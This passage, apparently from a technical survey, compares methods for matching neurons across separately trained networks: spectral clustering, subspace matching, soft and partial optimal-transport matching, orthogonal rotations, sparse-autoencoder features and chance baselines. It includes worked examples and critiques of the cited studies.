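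In the example at the start of this section, A's weight on each of its three partners is 0.68 after we scale all four neurons to variance 1. The procedure merges A with one of them, say B1, at 0.68. The link from this pair to B2 is the average of 0.68 (A with B2) and 0 (B1 with B2), so B2 joins at 0.34. B3 then joins at 0.23. If we cut the tree at 0.3, B3 drops out of the group, even though A depends equally on all three partners.

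In conv1, most of the smallest clusters contained one unit from each network. Some larger clusters were small shared subspaces, in which a few units of one network together carry the same information as a few units of the other. The two examples enlarged in the paper each contain four units from each network. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the merges are greedy and may be suboptimal. The clusters also reflect prediction in only one direction, because the lower-left block of $B$ reuses the weights of the upper-right block. A mapping trained in the opposite direction could replace the lower-left block.

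### Spectral clustering of the correlations

The other clustering method skips the mapping and starts from correlations. Li and colleagues built a table of correlations among all the units of both networks, within each network as well as between them, and kept only the values above a threshold $\tau$. The units then form a graph with links $c_{jk}$ between them. If we give each unit a number $v_j$, the sum

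$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} c_{jk}(v_j - v_k)^2$$

is small when strongly linked units have nearly equal numbers. This sum equals $v^\top L v$, where $L$ is the graph's Laplacian matrix, obtained by subtracting the table of links from a diagonal matrix of its row sums. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues are therefore the best ways of assigning the numbers. Spectral clustering takes $k$ of them, which gives each unit $k$ coordinates, and groups the units that lie close together using a standard procedure called k-means.

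One cluster contained four units from the first network and three from the second, all responding to green objects. Another cluster, in conv2, had three units from each network that responded to red and magenta objects. The evidence for grouping these units is the similarity of the image patches that activate them most. Li and colleagues did not test whether the second network's three green units can predict the first network's four.

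The number of clusters, $k$, strongly affects the result. With one cluster, every unit shares a cluster with units of the other network, so one could report that 100% of units match, whereas with as many clusters as units, none match. Li and colleagues advise choosing the $k$ at which the eigenvalues change abruptly, but they used 40 for conv1 and 100 for each of the other four layers, although conv3 has 50% more units than conv2. They then split any oversized clusters, which gave 43, 113, 130, 155 and 131 clusters in the five layers. Two of the conv1 clusters they show both detect edges at 45 degrees, so a smaller $k$ might have merged them.

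The threshold matters in a similar way. For conv2 they used 0.2, so two units need to share only 4% of their variance to be linked. In the example with A, B1, B2 and B3, a threshold of 0.2 links A to the other three neurons, and 0.5 links it to none of them.

Some clusters contain units from only one network and so have no counterpart in the other. The plots of cluster similarity for conv3 to conv5 omit all clusters after the hundredth, including these, so they don't show how common such clusters are.

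### Neuron activation subspace match

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, considered these methods somewhat heuristic and proposed an exact definition of a match between two groups of neurons. They represent a group by its span, the set of all weighted sums of its neurons' activation lists, because the next layer receives only weighted sums of activations. Two groups with the same span can therefore pass on the same information.

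Write $\mathbf{z}_v$ for neuron $v$'s list of activations. A group $X$ in one network and a group $Y$ in the other match at error level $\epsilon$ if

$$\operatorname{dist}(\mathbf{z}_x, \operatorname{span}(\mathbf{z}_Y)) \le \epsilon\,|\mathbf{z}_x| \ \text{ for every } x \in X, \qquad \operatorname{dist}(\mathbf{z}_y, \operatorname{span}(\mathbf{z}_X)) \le \epsilon\,|\mathbf{z}_y| \ \text{ for every } y \in Y.$$

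Two groups of neurons match when weighted sums of the neurons in each group reproduce the activation list of every neuron in the other, with an error of at most $\epsilon$ times the length of that list. An error level of 0.5 means reproducing at least 1 − 0.5² = 75% of the squared length. For two single neurons to match at this level, the cosine between their activation lists must be at least 0.87. Two neurons with a cosine of 0.5 match only at an error level of 0.87 or higher.

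The condition must hold in both directions, which the LASSO mapping doesn't require. Neuron A is exactly the sum of B1, B2 and B3, but A alone reproduces each of them with an error of 0.82, so the groups {A} and {B1, B2, B3} don't match. Suppose the first network also has a neuron A2 that fires on inputs 1 and 2, and a neuron A3 that fires on inputs 2 and 3. Then B1 = A − A3, B2 = A2 + A3 − A, and B3 = A − A2. The groups {A, A2, A3} and {B1, B2, B3} match exactly, even though no neuron in one is a copy of a neuron in the other.

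Wang and colleagues call a match simple if it is not a union of smaller matches, and they prove that every match is a union of simple matches. The match between the two groups of three is simple because none of their smaller subgroups match. Two networks have learned the same neurons if they have many simple matches with one neuron from each network, but they are similar only as wholes if all their simple matches are large.

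The union of two matches is always a match, because adding neurons to a group can only enlarge its span. Hence there is one largest match, which contains all the others, and Wang and colleagues call it the maximum match. They find it by elimination:

1. Start with all the neurons of both layers.
2. Remove every neuron of the first network that the remaining neurons of the second can't reproduce within the error level.
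3. Do the same for the second network, using the remaining neurons of the first.
4. Repeat until nothing more drops out.

A neuron that fails once can be removed safely because the other group only gets smaller, so the neuron would also fail later. If the first network contains only A and the second only B1, B2 and B3, then step 2 keeps A at an error level of 0.5, but step 3 removes all three B neurons. No neurons are then left to reproduce A, so A is removed too and the maximum match is empty.

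To find a simple match containing a chosen neuron, the algorithm starts from the maximum match and tries deleting the other neurons one at a time. It recomputes the maximum match after each deletion and keeps the deletion if the chosen neuron is still in the match. When the error level is above zero, a neuron can belong to many simple matches, and their number can grow exponentially with the size of the layer. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a randomised version several times to estimate the typical size of simple matches.

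### Low similarity, and doubts about the measure

The matching fraction is the share of all neurons, from both networks, that belong to the maximum match. Wang and colleagues measured it at several error levels in every layer of VGG and ResNet image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each experiment, they trained five networks from different seeds and averaged the fraction over all pairs. They describe it as very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in deep networks.

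Layers near the input and output sometimes had higher fractions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the networks sharing the same inputs and, since both are accurate, nearly the same outputs, which aligns these layers. Even in these layers, few simple matches were small, and Wang and colleagues conclude that almost no single neuron or small group learned a similar representation.

Much of the apparent conflict between this result and the good matches in AlexNet's first layer comes from the criterion. A pair of neurons with a cosine of 0.7 has an error of 0.71, so it would fail at an error level of 0.5. The elimination can also remove a neuron because its partners have failed.

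A referee's comments on the NIPS review page for *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) asked how large a maximum match must be to call two layers similar, and what the measure would give by chance. In the paper's supplement, two untrained networks matched each other to some extent. Wang and colleagues think this is because both sets of random weights come from the same distribution. A small fraction of matched neurons is therefore weak evidence of shared learning.

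The same referee pointed out that two networks might share a particular combination of all their neurons while no groups of neurons match. Johnson (2019), in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, made a related argument using two networks with two hidden neurons each. Johnson claimed that the networks give identical outputs although their hidden layers don't match, but as printed, their outputs differ for the input (1, 1). The first network's hidden activations are 1 and 1 and its output is 0, while the second's are 1 and 0 and its output is 1.

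Two layers can have an empty maximum match even when their networks compute the same function. For example, let the input $x$ be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. One network has neurons ReLU($x$) and ReLU(−$x$) and subtracts the second from the first. The other has neurons ReLU(2 + $x$) and ReLU(2 − $x$) and takes half their difference. Both networks output $x$. The smallest error in reproducing either of the second network's neurons from the first network's neurons is 0.43, and the smallest error in the other direction is 0.37. The maximum match is therefore empty at any error level below 0.43, even though the two layers share the combination that determines the output.

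Johnson also argues that two hidden layers should count as the same if their spans are isomorphic. This criterion is too weak, because any two spans with the same number of dimensions are isomorphic, whatever the neurons respond to.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) finds more similarity between seeds. It compares whole layers with an index called centred kernel alignment, which consistently identifies corresponding layers in networks trained from different initialisations. The networks agree mainly in the directions along which their activations vary most. The maximum match can still be tiny, because it counts only neurons that the other network reproduces almost completely. For example, a neuron that shares 60% of its squared length with the other network counts as unmatched at an error level of 0.5.

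Newer evidence for shared subspaces comes from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a few learned features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 of them on the same GPT-2 layer with different seeds. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a feature whose direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but one group recurred in almost none. The subspace spanned by these unstable features was still nearly the same from run to run.

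The result supports the idea that training runs with different seeds can learn different axes within a shared subspace, which is also how Li and colleagues interpreted their clusters. The evidence about separately trained networks is indirect, because all 96 autoencoders used activations from one model. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable features also filled about 60% of the available dimensions, and even two unrelated subspaces of that size would overlap considerably.

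### What a good sparse prediction shows

If a few units of one network predict a unit of another well, a later layer could rebuild that unit from them with a simple weighted sum. This doesn't make any of the few units the same neuron as the target, and the target may not predict them well. B1, B2 and B3 together explain all of A's variance, but A explains only 24% of the variance of each. Other units may also predict the target as well as the selected ones, since near-copies can replace one another.

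A good fit means little unless we know how many units the mapping uses. Suppose one network's layer has 96 uncorrelated units, and the other network's units are random rotations of them. A mapping that uses all 96 units predicts every target unit perfectly, although a typical unit's best single match has a correlation of only about 0.25. Large mappings can also fit by chance. A mapping fitted from 4,096 unrelated units to a target over 50,000 images explains about 8% of the target's variance on those images, and held-out images are needed to show that it has no predictive value.

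The number of units in a mapping is just as misleading without the fit, because a strong enough penalty would bring it down to zero. The conv2 mapping uses fewer units per predicted unit than the conv1 mapping (2.5 versus 4.7), but it also explains less of the variance (about 22% versus about 53% on the scale worked out above), so the lower number doesn't show that conv2 is closer to a one-to-one match.

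The count also depends on which weights are treated as zero. Li and colleagues counted weights that were "significantly non-zero" without giving a cut-off, while Csiszárik and colleagues used a cut-off of 10⁻⁴. An average can also hide differences between units. For example, an average of 4.7 could describe a layer in which most units need one or two partners and a few need twenty.

The natural comparison is the best single partner, which in conv1 explains at least 49% of the variance on average. The chosen mapping, with 4.7 partners, therefore gains at most 4 percentage points. The penalty probably reduces the variance the mapping explains by shrinking the weights. A fairer test would refit the selected units without the penalty and report the variance explained with one, two, five or more units. The matching fraction could then be defined as the share of neurons for which a few partners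 (for example, at most three) explain at least half of the variance, and it would have to be reported with both thresholds.

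## Soft matching and matching after a change of basis

A sparse mapping can relate layers of different widths, but it reconstructs neurons from mixtures of other neurons instead of pairing them. One-to-one assignment does pair neurons, but it leaves some neurons in the wider layer unmatched when the widths differ. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) extends assignment to layers of unequal width by splitting a neuron's match among several partners.

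### Moving mass between layers

Soft matching gives every neuron in a layer of $N$ neurons a mass of $1/N$, so each layer has a total mass of 1. A plan $P$ moves all of the mass in network A's layer onto network B's layer, and $P_{ij}$ is the amount that neuron $i$ sends to neuron $j$. The soft matching score is the best total correlation that any plan achieves:

$$s = \max_P \sum_{i,j} P_{ij} S_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j P_{ij} = \frac{1}{N_A}, \quad \sum_i P_{ij} = \frac{1}{N_B}, \quad P_{ij} \ge 0.$$

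Mathematicians call this problem optimal transport because it also describes finding the cheapest way to ship goods from warehouses to customers. *Representation Transfer by Optimal Transport* (2020) had already compared layers as sets of neurons in this way.

Suppose A has two neurons and B has three, with these scores:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

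Each neuron in A must send a mass of 1/2, and each neuron in B must receive 1/3. A1 fills B1 and sends its remaining 1/6 to B2. A2 fills B3 and also has 1/6 left, which can only go to B2.

| Best plan | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The score is 0.9/3 + 0.8/6 + 0.3/6 + 0.7/3 ≈ 0.72. Any exchange of mass lowers it. For example, if A2 sends more mass to B1 and A1 sends the same amount more to B2, the score falls by 0.2 per unit exchanged. Semi-matching gives a higher mean of 0.8 in both directions, because it doesn't have to pair A2 with B2.

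When the two layers have the same width, the best plan doesn't need to split any neuron. Every plan that splits is a weighted average of one-to-one pairings (the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem), so its score is the same weighted average of their scores and can't exceed the best of them. In the three-by-three matrix used earlier to compare pairing rules, the best assignment totals 1.80, so the soft matching score is 1.80/3 = 0.60. Splitting the mass equally between that assignment and one that totals 1.65 gives 0.575.

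### What the score rewards

Khosla and Williams also define a distance, which equals $\sqrt{2 - 2s}$ when every neuron's activations have mean 0 and length 1. It is the same in both directions and satisfies the triangle inequality, so two networks that are both close to a third must be fairly close to each other. Semi-matching has neither property. In their example, networks X and Y have three neurons each and nothing in common, while Z has six neurons, which are copies of those in X and Y. Semi-matching from X to Z and from Y to Z gives a score of 1, although X and Y score 0 with each other. Soft matching gives Z a score of 0.5 with each, because each has counterparts for only half of Z's mass.

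However, all of X's neurons recur in Z, so 0.5 is misleading as a measure of how many recur. Soft matching compares the proportions of each kind of neuron in the two layers, so a wide layer containing exactly two copies of every neuron in X would score 1 with X.

The score is also an average, so it isn't a matching fraction. One way to get a fraction is to add up the mass that moves between pairs above a threshold. In the two-by-three example, a threshold of 0.6 excludes only the 1/6 that moves from A2 to B2, which leaves 5/6, or 83%.

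Studies also differ in how they compute the score from the plan. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) mixes A's neurons according to the plan and correlates each mixture with the B neuron it is matched to. If A1 and A2 are uncorrelated, B2's correlation with their equal mixture is (0.8 + 0.3)/√2 = 0.78, whereas the transport formula uses the average of the two correlations, 0.55. The same plan then scores 0.79 instead of 0.72. The two versions agree when the layers have equal widths, because the plan then matches neurons one to one.

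Soft matching also extends to whole networks. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) computes a soft matching cost for every pair of layers, then solves a second transport problem to couple the layers. A later version, *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Hierarchical Optimal Transport*, lets a neuron spread its mass over several layers. It found that in vision and language models, early layers map to early layers and deeper layers keep their relative positions. This supports searching for matches at similar relative depths, even when two networks have different numbers of layers. But the transport plan must place all the mass, including that of neurons with no good match, so the evidence is more about whole layers than about the few neurons that match strongly.

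### Leaving some neurons unmatched

Like the full assignment, soft matching forces neurons with no counterpart into pairs. *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (Kapoor, Williams and Khosla, 2026) requires the plan to move only a fraction $s$ of the mass and lets neurons send or receive less than their full share. The table shows how the best plan for the two-by-three example changes as $s$ increases.

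| Fraction moved | Route added | Its correlation | Average over all routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | A1–B1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 1/2 | A1–B2 | 0.8 | 0.87 |
| 5/6 | A2–B3 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| 1 | A2–B2 | 0.3 | 0.72 |

Kapoor and colleagues choose the fraction by plotting the transport cost against the share of mass left behind and picking the point where the curve bends most. In this example, if the cost of a route is 1 minus its correlation, the cost per unit of mass rises from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3 and then jumps to 0.7. The sharpest bend is at a fraction of 5/6, so the rule drops only the route from A2 to B2. Each fraction corresponds to some score floor, so a floor anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 would give the same plan.

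The rule needs a curve with a clear bend. On a smooth curve, the rule may pick an arbitrary point, often near one end, so Kapoor and colleagues advise inspecting the curve. They call the rule a heuristic whose generality is unclear. The partial version also no longer satisfies the triangle inequality.

In a simulation, they compared a reference population of 100 neurons with two candidates. The first contained all 100 shared neurons plus 60 of pure noise, and the second contained 100 neurons, 80 of them shared. Ordinary soft matching scored the second candidate higher, 0.415 to 0.339, because shared neurons make up 80% of its mass and only 62.5% of the first candidate's. Partial matching scored the first higher, 0.715 to 0.645.

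Kapoor and colleagues interpret $s$ as the fraction of units that match, which is correct only when the two populations are the same size. In another simulation, the populations had 120 and 190 neurons and shared 100. The rule chose $s$ = 90/190, or 0.47, which is enough mass for 90 of the 100 true pairs. Those 90 neurons make up 47% of the larger population but 75% of the smaller one. Dropping more mass also never lowers the average correlation of the retained mass, so a partial score means little unless the study also reports $s$.

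Matches between brain recordings can be checked against known brain areas. Kapoor and colleagues matched voxels (small volumes) of visual cortex between two people and counted how often matched voxels came from the same area. Partial matching was more precise than full soft matching for all 15 pairs of areas they tested. The largest gain in precision, from 0.833 to 0.971, came from keeping only 42% of the voxels. A much simpler rule drops voxels whose responses vary too much when the person sees the same image again. With the stricter of two cut-offs, this rule did better than partial matching on eight of the pairs, worse on six and equally well on one.

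For artificial networks, they compared two ResNet-18 image classifiers trained on ImageNet from different seeds. Removing the units that partial matching left out raised the alignment of the remaining units almost as much as an exhaustive search did. The exhaustive search deletes one unit at a time and recomputes the matching, which takes on the order of $n^4 \log n$ steps for $n$ neurons, compared with $n^3 \log n$ for a single partial matching.

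They also report that ranking units by their correlation under ordinary soft matching fails badly. This is puzzling for two layers of equal width, where soft matching pairs units one-to-one. Dropping the worst pairs can't lower the average correlation, so the simple ranking deserves another test before being abandoned.

### Separating content from axes

Soft matching ignores the order of the neurons but still depends on which directions in activation space the neurons occupy. Suppose network A has two uncorrelated neurons, $a_1$ and $a_2$, with equal variance, and network B has

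$$b_1 = \frac{a_1 + a_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b_2 = \frac{a_1 - a_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

B's layer is A's layer rotated by 45 degrees and reflected, so the two layers carry the same information and the distance between any two inputs is the same in both. But three of the four correlations between their neurons are 0.71 and the fourth is −0.71, so the best soft matching score is 0.71.

Orthogonal Procrustes analysis finds the best such turn, the orthogonal matrix $Q$ that minimises $\lVert X - YQ \rVert$. Here $X$ and $Y$ hold the two layers' activations, with a row per input and a column per neuron. An orthogonal matrix can rotate and reflect but not stretch. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition of the score matrix, which splits the matrix into independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. With standardised activations and $N$ neurons in each layer, the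 sum of the singular values divided by $N$ is the highest average score that any orthogonal $Q$ can reach. In the example, both singular values are 1, so the score rises from 0.71 to 1.

A one-to-one pairing is itself an orthogonal matrix, so the score after the best rotation is never below the score of the best pairing. The gap between the two scores measures how much of the mismatch comes from the choice of axes, and any shortfall from 1 after the rotation is mismatch that a change of axes can't remove. If the score for two layers rises from 0.3 to 0.9 after the rotation, they hold nearly the same content, distributed differently across their neurons. If it rises only to 0.35, the layers differ in more than their axes.

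A fitted rotation, like a sparse mapping, should be tested on held-out inputs. For two unrelated layers of 4,096 neurons recorded on 50,000 images, the rotation scores about 0.24 on the images used to fit it, while the best one-to-one pairing scores about 0.02.

Researchers must also choose how flexible the map between networks can be. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) allows only orthogonal maps because they preserve the distances and angles between inputs, which a general linear map can change. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) proves that an orthogonal map can align two models closely if they roughly agree on the dot products between inputs. Csiszárik and colleagues allowed any linear map plus a constant and found that such maps could join layers of convolutional networks trained from different seeds with surprisingly high accuracy.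 A good fit with this kind of map is weaker evidence of similarity than a good fit with an orthogonal one, because the map can amplify directions that one network hardly uses.

Khosla and Williams tested whether separately trained networks share axes as well as content. They gradually rotated one network's layer, from no rotation to a full random rotation that served as the chance level, and recomputed the soft matching score at each step. If the axes were arbitrary, rotation would not change the score. Instead, it fell steadily with rotation for two ResNet20 classifiers with different seeds, in both early and late layers. It also fell when they compared ResNet20 with VGG16, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100. Kapoor and colleagues got the same result for their two ResNet-18 networks at every fraction of matched mass, so the best-matched units don't account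 for the whole effect.

These experiments show that the networks' axes agree more than random axes would, at least in image classifiers. Measuring how far the axes fall short of full agreement also requires the comparison with the best fitted rotation.

### When no rotation fits

Superposition can defeat the rotation test too. Suppose two networks both store the same four independent features, $x_1$ to $x_4$, in layers of two neurons whose activations can be negative. A's neurons are $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_3 - x_4$, and B's are $x_1 - x_3$ and $x_2 - x_4$. The correlations are

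| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| A2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The singular values are 1 and 0, so the best rotation scores 0.5, no better than the best pairing. The networks contain the same features, but each cancels different features against each other, and rotation can't undo that. But if features are never negative and only one is active at a time, each network's activations identify the feature exactly. In A, for example, a positive first neuron means feature 1 and a negative one means feature 2. Comparing these recovered features instead of the neurons would give a perfect match.

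*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* proves that if both networks mix the same sparse features, and the mixing is regular enough for an exact method to recover them, the recovered features match one to one with a score of 1. In practice, researchers use sparse autoencoders, which recover features only approximately.

The study first tested this on the pairs of toy networks from the first section, which store up to 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. It trained a separate sparse autoencoder with 64 features on each network and computed soft matching on the 20% of the data held out from autoencoder training. For the networks with 16 and 32 neurons, the score was much higher between the two sets of sparse features than between the raw neurons. The sparse-feature score approached 1 for the 32-neuron networks, which represent nearly all 64 features.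 It fell for the 8-neuron networks, possibly because the two networks in each pair stored different features.

The experiment on full-sized networks used pairs of ResNet50 classifiers and pairs of ViT-B/16 vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet. The two networks in each pair differed only in their seed. The features came from autoencoders trained on an intermediate and a deep layer, and the samples were 50,000 validation images.

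| Network | Intermediate layer | Deep layer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | score fell | score rose |
| ViT-B/16 | score rose | score rose more |

The study attributes this pattern to stronger superposition in deeper layers, where features are sparser. In ResNet50's intermediate layer, each neuron may already represent close to a single feature, so the autoencoder's errors outweigh the benefit of separating features.

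Linear regression can undo any linear mixing, so its score doesn't depend on the axes. When regression was applied to the same networks, predicting one network's sparse features from the other's worked less well than predicting neurons from neurons, except for the 32-neuron toy networks. The autoencoders therefore lost some shared information, but soft matching still usually improved, as one would expect if the raw neurons held similar features along different axes.

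The explanation isn't proven for the ImageNet networks, because nobody knows their true features. The autoencoders may have constructed new representations instead of separating old ones, a limitation acknowledged in the study. The study's control replaced only one network's trained autoencoder with a randomly weighted one, so it doesn't show how high two unrelated dictionaries could score. The ceiling on the score is also below 1, because autoencoders with different seeds learn partly different features even from the same activations, as Gerasimov and colleagues found.

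### One dictionary for nine language models

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) combined sparse features with a fitted rotation. The main experiment used nine versions of the language model Pythia-70m (about 70 million parameters), each trained from a different seed. McCann recorded the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and updates, at seven points in each model, using 256 sequences of 256 tokens from the Pile.

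At each point, an autoencoder trained on the first model supplied a dictionary of 4,096 features. McCann applied this dictionary to the first model and to each of the other eight, and correlated each feature's activations in the first model with its activations in the other model across tokens. McCann then fitted an orthogonal rotation from the other model's residual stream to the first model's and repeated the comparison. The ranges below are across the seven points, with each value averaged over the eight pairs of models.

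| | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation per feature | 0.01–0.08 | 0.25–0.44 |
| Features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0–8.3% | 15.1–50.8% |

These percentages are of dictionary features (directions in the residual stream) rather than neurons, so they aren't comparable with the roughly 1% of matching neurons in GPT-2 medium.

The low figures before the rotation are unsurprising, because the meaning of each position in the residual stream depends on the seed. Reordering the positions would hardly help, since the fitted rotations were no closer to a reordering than random rotations are. Neurons inside the layers, unlike these positions, have a privileged basis, so the result doesn't contradict the matching neurons found in GPT-2.

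McCann also reports how well the first model's autoencoder reconstructs another model's activations. The autoencoder usually did worse than predicting the mean before the rotation, but explained 85–99% of the variance after it. This is weak evidence of shared features, because a rotation that only lines up the main directions of variation could also produce a good reconstruction. In a small transformer trained on sequences of brackets, the same kind of autoencoder explained 94–98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. The correlations in the table are more informative because a high correlation requires the two models to agree token by token.

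Another of McCann's findings casts doubt on the dictionaries. Autoencoders trained separately on each seed had feature directions that matched across models with an average best cosine of 0.91–0.93 before any rotation. If the models' axes differ by a random rotation, the directions should differ too, and the best cosine among 4,096 unrelated directions in 512 dimensions is only about 0.16. The autoencoders may have all started from the same random weights and moved little during training on a small sample. The dictionaries would then consist largely of arbitrary directions, and the rise to 15–51% would show that the models share content after a rotation, but not that they share particular features.

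## Baselines: how high would the scores be by chance

Every neuron has a best-scoring partner in the other network, even if the two networks have nothing in common. A best correlation of 0.3 therefore means little until we know what the best of equally many meaningless candidates would score. A baseline estimates this by repeating the same search with candidates that can't be matches. Studies have used shuffled inputs, random mixtures of neurons and untrained networks, with chance levels ranging from almost 0 to more than 0.5.

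### The best of many scores

Two unrelated neurons rarely have a correlation of exactly 0. In the five-token example from the section on scores, reordering neuron B's activations from 1, 0, 2, 5, 2 to 5, 2, 1, 0, 2 changes the correlation with neuron A from 0.93 to −0.69. Over all possible orders, the average correlation is 0 and the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{N-1}$ for $N$ samples, whatever the two neurons' activations are. The standard deviation is 0.5 for five tokens and 0.01 for 10,000.

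On 10,000 samples, a single unrelated pair would rarely exceed 0.03. But a neuron compared with all of GPT-2 medium has 98,304 candidates, and we keep only the best. With many samples, chance correlations roughly follow a normal distribution, for which the probability of landing more than $z$ standard deviations above the mean is at most about $e^{-z^2/2}$. Among $n$ candidates, the expected number above that level is then about $n e^{-z^2/2}$, which falls to 1 at $z = \sqrt{2\ln n}$. Multiplying by the standard deviation gives the approximate largest chance correlation:

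$$r_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{N}}.$$

For $n$ = 98,304, the best candidate's correlation is about 4.8 standard deviations above 0, which is 0.048 with 10,000 samples and 0.0005 with 100 million. The formula slightly overestimates this, and a more exact calculation gives 4.4 standard deviations, or 0.044 with 10,000 samples.

The number of candidates has little effect on the chance level, which depends on the logarithm of that number. Searching one layer of 4,096 neurons instead of all 24 layers lowers it by about 15%. The number of independent samples matters much more. As calculated earlier, 10 million tokens provide only about 19,500 independent samples when both neurons stay on or off through whole stretches of text. The highest chance correlation among such neurons is about 0.034, compared with 0.0015 if every token were independent.

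The normal approximation also fails for neurons that rarely fire. Suppose every neuron fires on 10 of 10 million tokens, always at the same strength. The probability that a given candidate fires on any of the same tokens as the reference neuron is about 1 in 100,000, so among 98,304 candidates there is about a 63% chance that at least one does. A single shared token gives a correlation of 0.1, more than sixty times what the formula predicts.

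### Shuffling the inputs

The shuffled-input baseline avoids these approximations by using the recorded activations. We shuffle one network's activations across tokens, so that its value for token 5,000 is compared with the other network's value for some other token, and then score and pair the neurons as before. Each neuron keeps the same values, so a neuron that rarely fires still rarely fires. If we shuffle every neuron in the network the same way, the neurons also keep their correlations with one another.

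With the 100 million tokens that Gurnee and colleagues used, this baseline would be close to zero for most neurons, and almost any neuron would beat it. Beating it shows only that the two networks' responses are related, which is true of practically any two networks trained on similar data. Two language models reading the same text both respond to punctuation, to the language of the text and to whether it is code. Two neurons that are each slightly more active on code might have a correlation of 0.1, hundreds of times the chance level, but no one would call them the same neuron.

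The baseline is more informative when there are fewer samples. For AlexNet's fully connected layers, with 4,096 candidate neurons and 50,000 images, the formula gives a baseline of 0.018. With 500 images, it would give 0.18.

Shuffling single tokens breaks up the long stretches over which some neurons stay active. The shuffled data then behave like independent samples, so the baseline is too low for neurons that track topic or genre. Shuffling whole documents of equal length, or shifting one network's activations by a large random number of tokens, would keep most of these stretches intact.

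### Rotating the neurons

Gurnee and colleagues chose a harder comparison, replacing one network's neurons with random mixtures of them while both networks still read the same tokens. For each layer, they multiplied the activations by a square matrix of normally distributed random numbers (4,096 by 4,096 in GPT-2 medium). Each row of the matrix produces one mixture, a weighted sum of all the neurons in the layer. They then found each reference neuron's highest correlation with any mixture, as they had with the real neurons.

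This rotation baseline tests the hypothesis that the neuron axes are no better than random ones. In some parts of a network, this is true by construction. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words. Multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix, and the next layer's weights by its inverse, leaves the model's output unchanged, so the positions in the list have no special meaning. In such a space, random mixtures of units would match another network's units as well as the original units do.

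A layer of four neurons shows what rotation does to a perfect match. Suppose B1 to B4 are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the reference neuron A is an exact copy of B1. One possible rotation replaces the four with

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(B_1+B_2+B_3+B_4),\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(B_1+B_2-B_3-B_4),\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(B_1-B_2+B_3-B_4),\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(B_1-B_2-B_3+B_4).$$

A has a correlation of 0.5 with each of them, so its best score falls from 1 to 0.5.

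A matrix of random normal numbers is only approximately a rotation. In 4,096 dimensions its rows are nearly perpendicular, and the cosine between two of them is typically about 0.016. After rescaling, the matrix changes the distance between two given inputs by about 1%, whereas a true rotation preserves it. The baseline uses only a neuron's best correlation with any single mixture, so a true rotation would give nearly the same result in a layer this wide.

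A layer can have special axes that differ from one network to the next. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested separately whether a layer has special axes and whether networks share them. They took a small image classifier with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, rotated the first layer's values before the activation function, froze that layer and retrained the rest. They then did the same with each later layer in turn. Retraining couldn't undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as when the frozen layers had random weights. The axes therefore matter within a single network.

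But networks trained from different starting points did not settle on the same axes. When the first two blocks of layers were copied from one network into a second, and the rest of the second was trained from a new random start, the two networks' neurons matched much better. This held for both a convolutional network and a Vision Transformer. The axes in later layers thus seem to depend partly on the early layers. A neuron whose match score does not beat the rotation baseline may therefore still lie on an axis that is special in its own network.

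### How high the rotation baseline is

The level depends on how many directions the layer's activations vary along. Suppose there are $d$ uncorrelated, equally strong directions, and the reference neuron is some combination of them. We can then represent the neuron and each random mixture as arrows in $d$ dimensions, and their correlation is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. The probability that a random arrow has a cosine above $r$ with a given one is roughly $(1-r^2)^{d/2}$. With $n$ mixtures, the expected number above $r$ falls to 1 when $n(1-r^2)^{d/2} = 1$, so the best correlation is about

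$$r_{\text{rot}} \approx \sqrt{1 - n^{-2/d}}.$$

The table uses $n$ = 98,304.

| Equally strong directions, $d$ | 4,096 | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best correlation with a random mixture | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

This formula also runs slightly high. For 100 directions, a more exact calculation gives 0.42.

When $d$ is large, the expression is close to $\sqrt{2\ln n/d}$, which is the chance formula for shuffled inputs with the number of directions in place of the number of samples. More data therefore reduces the shuffled baseline towards zero but does not change the rotation baseline. This calculation is for a reference neuron that is an exact combination of the other layer's neurons. If the best combination has a correlation of only 0.5 with the reference neuron, the rotation baseline is about half as high.

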